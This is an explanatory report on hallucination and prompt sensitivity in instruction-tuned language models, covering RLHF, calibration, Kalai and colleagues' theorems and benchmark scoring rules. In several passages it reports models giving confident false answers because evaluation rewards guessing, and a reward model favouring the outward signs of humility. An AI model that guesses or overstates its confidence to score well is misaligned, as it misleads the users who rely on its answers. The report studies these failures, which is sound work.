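# Hallucination and Prompt Sensitivity in Instruction-Tuned Language Models

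## What instruction tuning changes and which errors remain

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In later stages, called instruction tuning, they train it to follow requests. Chatbots and coding assistants are instruction-tuned models. These models still state falsehoods with confidence, and their answers still change when a user rewords a question without changing its meaning.

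### From next-word prediction to following requests

A model fresh from pretraining continues a request as it would any other text. Given "What is 5 + 5 × 5?", it is likely to produce another exercise or a row of multiple-choice options, because questions like this often appear in worksheets on the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports real cases from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020. GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of code with four options labelled A to D, though it did answer the question in about half of attempts. It responded to a French instruction to write a story about a time-travelling frog with three more story instructions. Pretraining favours likely text, and as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the training text has no labels that mark statements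 as true or false.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to sample requests, and developers continue training the model on these pairs. For the sum, someone might write "30, because multiplication comes before addition". The model learns to respond to requests with answers of that kind.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates several answers to one request and people rank them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Equal scores mean even odds, and an answer that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far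 from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The procedure does not itself check arithmetic, so if the people ranking the answers preferred a well-explained wrong answer of "50" to a bare "30", the correct answer, the reward would favour the 50.

Developers have since added reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program replaces the reward model. The program checks whether the final number is 30, or runs generated code against a set of tests, and rewards answers that pass. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. It needs a known answer or a test, so it suits mathematics and code better than advice or summaries.

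### What InstructGPT improved

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT from GPT-3 using only SFT and RLHF. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement. The team used roughly 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the rankings, with four to nine answers to rank for each prompt, and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the model, OpenAI reported that the tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, and described it as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had. On that account, tuning adds few facts and mostly changes which of its learned continuations the model produces.

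The gain was still large. The contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

InstructGPT also invented less content than GPT-3. On closed-domain tasks, where the output should contain only information from the input, the contractors found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, against 41% for GPT-3. This comparison pools models of different sizes, and the tasks were a small share of customer requests, since summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up under 9% of the prompts in the ranking data. It also doesn't measure accuracy about the world, which Ouyang and colleagues tested with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In their introduction,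 they report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while in their results section they call the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that InstructGPT still made up facts and lost track of requests with several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model gave a paragraph of theories, attributed some of them to experts, and mentioned a lack of scientific evidence only near the end. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that no one could accurately predict the outcome.

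Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the sock answer came from a shortage of false premises in the training prompts. They attributed the pumpkin answer to their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters and so led the reward model to favour hedging. They did not test either explanation, but both are plausible, and the second shows how a reward meant to encourage good judgement can end up encouraging its outward signs. This is easier to believe because the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. They were also told to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the training reward and the test measured somewhat different things.

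### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or unsupported by the supplied source. The term covers three cases, which require different checks.

Some outputs make false claims about the world. OpenAI researchers, including Adam Kalai, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong. Inventing a specific item, such as a title, quotation or lab value, is called fabrication, and detecting it requires an outside source.

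Other outputs go beyond a document that the user supplied. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that is given a passage on how plastic pollution harms marine life and answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, a claim that is not in the passage. In another example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds a date for the manuscript that appears nowhere in the reference text. The date may well be right, but an addition like this would still be an error in a summary of a contract or a patient's notes, because the reader would assume it came from the document.

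The third case is failed reasoning, as when a model answers 50 to the sum above. The model isn't missing a fact, so looking things up would not help; correcting the error requires redoing the steps. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes logically contradictory content, and this report's definition also does when the conclusion is false. Alansari and Luqman go further and count ignored instructions, such as a full paragraph in reply to a request for one sentence. But an overlong summary asserts nothing false, and counting it would make it less clear what a hallucination rate measures.

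### Abstention and calibration

A model can also abstain, which means replying "I don't know" or otherwise giving no specific answer instead of guessing. Each response is then correct, wrong or an abstention, and accuracy measures only the share that are correct. OpenAI published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the first three.

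| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini because it guesses more, and a scoreboard that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing. But its error rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is almost three times as high. The table also shows that a hallucination rate means little without its denominator. The wrong answers from gpt-5-thinking-mini are 26% of all questions, 54% of the questions it attempted, and 33% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

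Deciding well when to abstain depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Calibration is separate from knowledge, and OpenAI argues that it takes much less computation. For example, a small model that can't read Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that can read some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A calibrated model that answers every question will still be wrong on a fifth of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Preventing such errors also requires a confidence threshold below which the model abstains.

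### Why the same question gets different answers

The most familiar cause of varying answers is deliberate random sampling. At each step the network gives every possible next token a score z, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support model picks among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order gets 64% of the probability, escalating the case 20%, asking for clarification 14% and denying the request 2%. The lookup's share rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

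Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make the output repeatable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how one prompt can give different tokens at temperature zero depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and the order can change with the size of the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the output from different text.

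Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded such a swap. In one run the word "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%; in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of graphics processor, processor count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. This is close to the worst case, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems and each one moves the score by more than 3 points. On a larger mathematics benchmark, the same model's deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers in place of the usual 16-bit format, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared. A team that runs its own hardware can therefore get most of this repeatability by using 32-bit numbers, but a customer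 of a hosted service usually cannot, since other people's requests help determine the batch.

Changed wording is the remaining cause. Engineers can control the other two, the random draw and the arithmetic, but users choose the words. Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a model's answers or scores when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not.

Average accuracy can hide sensitivity to phrasing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put 1,040 SimpleQA questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, first in the original wording and then in several paraphrases, with random sampling switched off. The model got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common outcome across all wordings. Between the two measures, however, about 45 questions went from right to not right, and about 46 went the other way. Including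 moves between wrong answers and abstentions, the outcome changed on 13.9% of questions. The model answered only 25% of questions correctly in every wording, so about a third of its original successes depended on the phrasing.

Some answers may have changed because the paraphrase altered the question's meaning. To guard against that, the team used an LLM judge, normally a language model that grades another model's answers, to check that each paraphrase asked for the same information. A second model checked that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the result on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, which is good but leaves room for a few false alarms. An LLM judge can also hallucinate and be sensitive to prompt wording. The arithmetic effects at temperature zero could account for a further share of the changes, so the fairest baseline is the same question, unchanged, asked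 several times. Neither reservation looks large enough to explain the whole effect. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. Paraphrasing questions about pathology slides for four models caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but the answers to 8% to 23% of the items changed.

### Unattended use

A person who reads each answer can catch some of these errors, but in unattended use the output takes effect before anyone checks it. The model is then often an agent, using tools over several steps. In Hydari and Iqbal's support example, the text that looks up an order and the text that escalates the case differ by a few tokens, which determine what happens to the customer. If the software samples from the example's toy probabilities at a temperature of 1, about 19 of every 1,000 identical requests end in a denial.

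Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether such a system is acceptable, partly because it counts wrong answers and abstentions the same way. A workflow can pass abstentions to staff, but wrong answers go through. On the SimpleQA figures above, choosing the more accurate model would let through 75 errors per 100 questions instead of 26.

The average also doesn't show which requests fail. Two systems might each handle 95% of refund requests correctly. If one always fails on orders from abroad, its operator can discover this by testing and send those orders to a person. The other fails on one request in twenty of any kind, depending on how the customer phrased it. Its operator can't identify a category of requests to send to a person, and two customers with the same claim can get different decisions.

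## Mathematical arguments for why models guess

Models often guess when they don't know an answer, instead of abstaining. In November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a confident, wrong expansion of the acronym PGGB, one of them "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the most developed mathematical account of this behaviour in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They argue that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. They support the first claim with theorems, and the second with a short proof about test scores and an inference about how developers respond to those scores.

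### Generating text and judging it

To show that pretraining creates errors, Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. They split a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with a falsehood in it. They assume that the training text is sampled from a probability distribution p that gives no probability to errors. This assumption favors the model, since real training text contains many errors. The model generates text from its own distribution q, and err is the total probability that q gives to the texts in E.

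Now take a pile of texts, half of them drawn from the source and half picked evenly at random from the errors, and label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can do this with a simple rule: accept a text if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. Let M be the share of texts that the rule labels wrongly. Theorem 1 is then:

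err ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts the rule accepts and the total probability that the source gives them. When both terms are small, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it mislabels texts.

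The proof handles false acceptances and false rejections separately. Suppose the rule accepts an error. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model must generate this one with probability above 1/|E|, or the rule would have rejected it. It therefore adds more than twice as much to err as to M. Now suppose the rule rejects valid texts that make up 20% of the source. If δ is near zero, the model must also put about 20% of its probability on rejected texts. Valid texts can account for little of that, because each rejected text has probability at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together have at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to errors. The rejected valid texts add only 10% to M, because half the pile came from the source, so the contribution to err is again about twice the contribution to M.

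A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the source states someone's birthday, but the training sample omits that statement. Ignoring leap years, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore mislabels half the pile, so M is 1/2, and because it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's true error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

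A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model puts all its probability on a reply that the source rarely gives, so δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to zero or below.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining pushes models away from that escape. It minimises the average of −log q(x) over the training text, a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Write q(T) and p(T) for the total probability that the model and the source give to the accepted texts. If a developer multiplied the model's probability for each accepted text by a factor k, and then rescaled everything to add up to 1, the loss would change by

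log(1 + (k − 1)·q(T)) − p(T)·log k.

The slope of this expression at k = 1 is q(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. So whenever δ isn't zero, a small change in k would lower the loss. If the network is flexible enough to make this change, and training continues until no small change helps, δ ends up near zero.

Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster would meet a similar standard if their average forecast chance of rain matched the share of days on which it rained, even if the individual forecasts were poor. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite having learned nothing, so a small δ doesn't show that a model is good. It matters here because a model with a small δ can't avoid errors by being miscalibrated, so its error rate depends on M, which measures how well it can tell valid texts from errors.

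A model can handle spelling very well because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. OpenAI's September 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoided the mistake by spelling the word out. Birthdays are harder because no pattern connects a person to a date, so a model cannot work out the date by reasoning.

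### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 3 puts a number on errors about such arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single right answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. The source sometimes answers a question and sometimes abstains, and both count as valid. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Whatever the training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%:

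err ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the paper's example, 20% of the birthday facts in the training set appear exactly once. A pretrained model should then hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point, so the exact bound is about 19% when δ is zero. With a million examples, the √N term alone lowers the bound by 12 points. The bound is therefore informative only for very large training sets, like those of language models. It also fits the observation that models seldom get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times.

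Facts seen once in training can help predict errors on facts never seen, through an estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds counted in a survey belong to species that were seen only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared.

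The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* then relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers the model never saw, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn after training ended. The labelling rule is fixed by then, and on average it is right about them only half the time. M is therefore at least about half the share of unseen facts, and Theorem 1 doubles this bound.

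The supplement also describes an algorithm that comes very close to the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data. On a question it has not seen answered, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model is perfectly calibrated in the sense of δ, and its error rate is almost exactly s. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model like this one copies how often the source abstains. If the source answers questions about a person's birthday nine times out of ten, so does the model, even if the date never appeared in its training data.

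### Earlier and later versions of the theorem

Theorem 3 extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their model takes no prompts and never abstains. It generates statements such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday", a kind of statement that is usually false when invented. They proved that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. They define calibration over whole facts because one fact can be worded in many ways and the probability of any single wording means little. They also warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

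Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their simulations show that more novelty in the training set increases hallucination, as the theorem predicts. However, Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so a singleton rate can't be used to predict how often a particular model will hallucinate. When they deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on well-learned facts, hallucination fell.

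Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination in the framework of Kalai and Vempala. Suppose at most K statements are true and |U| statements do not appear in the training data. If a model gives any probability to unseen statements, then with probability at least 1 − K/|U| it gives some to false ones. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements gives most of it to false ones, because true ones are rare. If it concentrates on one unseen statement, it has no way to pick a true one.

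This result depends largely on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for lunch orders but not for arithmetic, where a rule determines whether 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has ever written the comparison down. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination in models that still produce new statements. If "I don't know" appears in the training data, it is not a new statement, so a model can say it without the result applying.

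The singleton bound also does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Researchers list their publications on web pages and CVs, and others cite them, so most titles appear in the training data many times. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, which puts the bound close to zero. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the network models the facts less reliably than a plain database of titles would. A lower bound near zero is compatible with any error rate, so invented references do not contradict the theorem, but their explanation is a conjecture that the theorem does not support. In practice, a program can look up a reference that appears in many places, whereas a birthday printed in one obituary may be in no database.

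### From pretrained to tuned models

Theorem 1 holds for any distribution q, so it also applies to instruction-tuned models. But reinforcement learning trains a model to produce high-scoring answers instead of minimising cross-entropy loss, so the argument that δ is small no longer applies. If δ is large, the lower bound on the error rate can fall to zero or below, and the theorem then doesn't imply that the model must make errors.

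There is some evidence that tuning changes calibration. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. This result only suggests that δ grew, because δ is not the same as calibration over four answer options. A heading in the OpenAI preprint gives the conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable only for base (pretrained) models.

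The mathematics shows that a pretrained model with a small δ must make errors about arbitrary facts that it rarely saw, and that a tuned model that avoids those errors must have a large δ. It does not show that a tuned model must hallucinate, or how often. Since tuned models still hallucinate, there must be another explanation, and Kalai and colleagues look for it in how developers test their models.

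### Scoring rules and the value of a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever c is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove in Observation 1 that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

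A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns c − (1 − c)L on average. This is more than the zero points for abstaining when c(1 + L) > L, which gives the threshold

t = L/(1 + L).

To maximize its expected score, a model should answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. Graders can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. For example, if "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

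The table below shows this for four penalties. Its last two columns apply the penalties to OpenAI's published SimpleQA figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) and o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong).

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
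| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini leads only when errors are free or nearly free. A penalty of about 0.04 points, one twenty-fifth of the value of a correct answer, is enough to reverse the order. But at a penalty of 1, both models already score below zero, which a program that always replied "I don't know" would earn. Neither model knew about any penalty when it took the test, so these scores show how the ranking depends on the scoring rule and not how the models would behave under it.

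The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with a false statement about how many people a lift can carry. A student who wants a hint may be happy with a confidence threshold of 50%, but an unattended program that issues refunds may need one well above 90%.

The team examined ten benchmarks that feature in influential leaderboards to see how often guessing goes unpenalized. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's code fixes a real software fault and gives an honest "I could not fix this" the same score as a broken fix. The exception, WildBench, uses an LLM judge to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply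 with some hallucinations, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

This survey supports the claim that leaderboards reward guessing. The claim that they also cause tuned models to guess is an inference. It is plausible because developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by their effect on scores, but the study did not retrain any model under different scoring. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. gpt-5-thinking-mini faced the same leaderboards as its rivals but abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions, so leaderboards do not make guessing inevitable. Human raters who prefer confident answers could also push a model towards guessing, through the reward model. Experiments that train models with a reward for abstention test the causal claim more directly.

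### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. A hidden penalty would force every model to use one fixed compromise between guessing and abstaining.

In February 2026 they tried this on all 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination, in this case a consistency check. The model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the program outputs the first one, and if not, it outputs "I don't know". The table shows the average score per question. With a closed rubric, the model received only the question.

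| Model | Consistency check | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
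| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The closed-rubric score at L = 0 is plain accuracy, and the check lowered it for every model, by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it also reduced errors. The error rate is the gap between the closed-rubric scores at L = 0 and L = 1, since the latter subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The check cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5.

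With an open rubric, the check raised the score at every penalty above L = 0. At L = 0, the instructions tell the model always to make its best guess, so abstaining would be pointless. The team therefore replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers, and this step produced the gain of one or two points. The penalty accounted for much of the gain even when the model wasn't told about it, since the check also raised every score at L = 1 under the closed rubric. The open rubric also let the model adjust to the penalty. Simply stating the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did when the penalty was hidden.

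The models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that the share of right answers among the answers given was below the threshold t. At L = 9, the models were told to answer only if they were more than 90% likely to be right, but fewer than 90% of their answers were right. The models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, in every case but one, but they still overestimated their accuracy. An operator who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" should therefore not expect 90% of the answers to be right.

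A smaller test compared GPT-5-mini with o4-mini again. Under the closed rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When told that errors carried no penalty and that it should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, overtaking o4-mini, whose accuracy stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy under the closed rubric came from caution, not a lack of knowledge.

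Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely state a threshold, so models may behave differently in ordinary use than under an open rubric. The operator of an unattended system can more easily state one, because the operator writes the instructions and can estimate how serious an error would be.

### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

An older line of argument holds that no scoring rule could remove hallucination, because no computer program can be right about everything. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved a version of this with diagonalisation, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some family, including every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define a "truth" that differs from h₀'s answer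 on s₀, from h₁'s answer on s₁, and so on down the diagonal, so each model is wrong at least once. If the truth on each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

The proof does not depend on architecture, training data or prompts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem also covers a second model used to correct the first, because that model is a computable program too. The paper also gives an example in which the correct answers are not artificially constructed. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A model that answers every such question must be wrong on infinitely many of them. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could correct those with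 a table and obtain the program that Turing showed to be impossible. The example has practical relevance because people ask chatbots whether loops in their code will terminate.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue from models' limited capacity. A file of c bits can describe at most about 2^c different models, while the number of possible sets of arbitrary facts grows far faster as questions get longer. Almost every such set therefore contains facts that a model of that size gets wrong if it always answers.

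All of these proofs require the model to answer. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question and count any other output as a hallucination, which would normally include "I don't know". In the proof about programs that stop, the model may reply only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal but count it as a different failure, incompleteness. If hallucination is defined as a false or unsupported claim, a model can avoid it by refusing to answer. OpenAI gives the example of a program with a table of questions and answers and a calculator. The program can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

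That program is nearly useless, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. The remaining question is how much a system can answer before it starts to make errors, and this has theoretical limits too. According to work cited in OpenAI's preprint, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

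The diagonal argument also gives little information about how often models are wrong. For each model, it constructs a ground truth that the model gets wrong, but that ground truth need not match our world. Even if a model gets infinitely many questions wrong, those can be a tiny share of the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in its title. The failure rate on questions users actually ask matters more to an operator than a proof that some failing question exists.

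### Whether a model can tell when it does not know

The reply that a model can abstain assumes that it can recognise its own ignorance. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal to OpenAI's preprint, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that it cannot. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, learns which tokens tend to go together in text. On their account, it has no access to the world and no separate signal for a missing fact. A gap in its knowledge and an unusual turn of phrase both appear as weak statistical associations, and in either case the network fills in something that sounds coherent. It produces "I don't know" as it does any other string of tokens, when the context resembles contexts where people wrote it. If they are right, better scoring might make a model express uncertainty more often without teaching it to recognise when it doesn't know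 the answer.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's remedy is a Licensing Oracle, a separate program that compares each answer with a structured database and makes the model abstain when it can't confirm the answer. In tests on questions about American rivers and about philosophers, no false answer got through. They also report that the language model alone still gave false answers after prompting or fine-tuning had taught it that it could abstain. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination.

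The Oracle results show only that an outside check can be sufficient where a complete database exists. A filter that passes only answers matching a correct database will pass only correct answers, whichever model produced them. This doesn't show that the network lacks useful information about its own reliability, and Ackermann and Emanuilov offer no separate proof of that.

The experiments in *Nature* suggest otherwise. Under the closed rubric, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When instructed to guess, it answered many more questions, but only about 9% of the additional answers were right. The 9% figure is approximate because the new instructions may also have changed some of the answers it was already giving. If its abstentions had been unrelated to what it knew, the two percentages should have been close. The consistency check, which used only a second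 answer from the same model and the model's own comparison of the two, is further evidence. It removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5.

A learned cue can therefore be useful even if nothing in the network counts as self-knowledge. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case about the errors that remain. With the check in place, the four models still answered between 9% and 20% of all questions wrongly, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. Catching those errors requires information from outside the model, which a database can supply only for the facts it holds. The Oracle has to abstain on any other question, and if the database contains a mistake, the Oracle will approve answers that repeat it.

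## Benchmarks that count false answers

A hallucination benchmark combines a set of questions with a rule for deciding which answers are false. Some benchmarks use short questions with one right answer. Others test whether each claim in a long answer is true, or whether an answer stays within the contents of a supplied document. These choices can affect the result more than the choice of model. GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a hallucination rate of about 1% on one benchmark of long answers and about 65% on another.

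### Short questions answered from memory

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) asks for facts that have one short, undisputed answer and should not change over time. A grading model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Short, undisputed answers make grading simple, but they also make the questions easy for a model that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking got 95.1% right with search. Since an estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, better models have only about two points left to gain. Without search, SimpleQA still separates models well, with accuracy ranging from 37% to 71% in the open-rubric experiment.

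AA-Omniscience is harder and counts wrong answers against a model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The team also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

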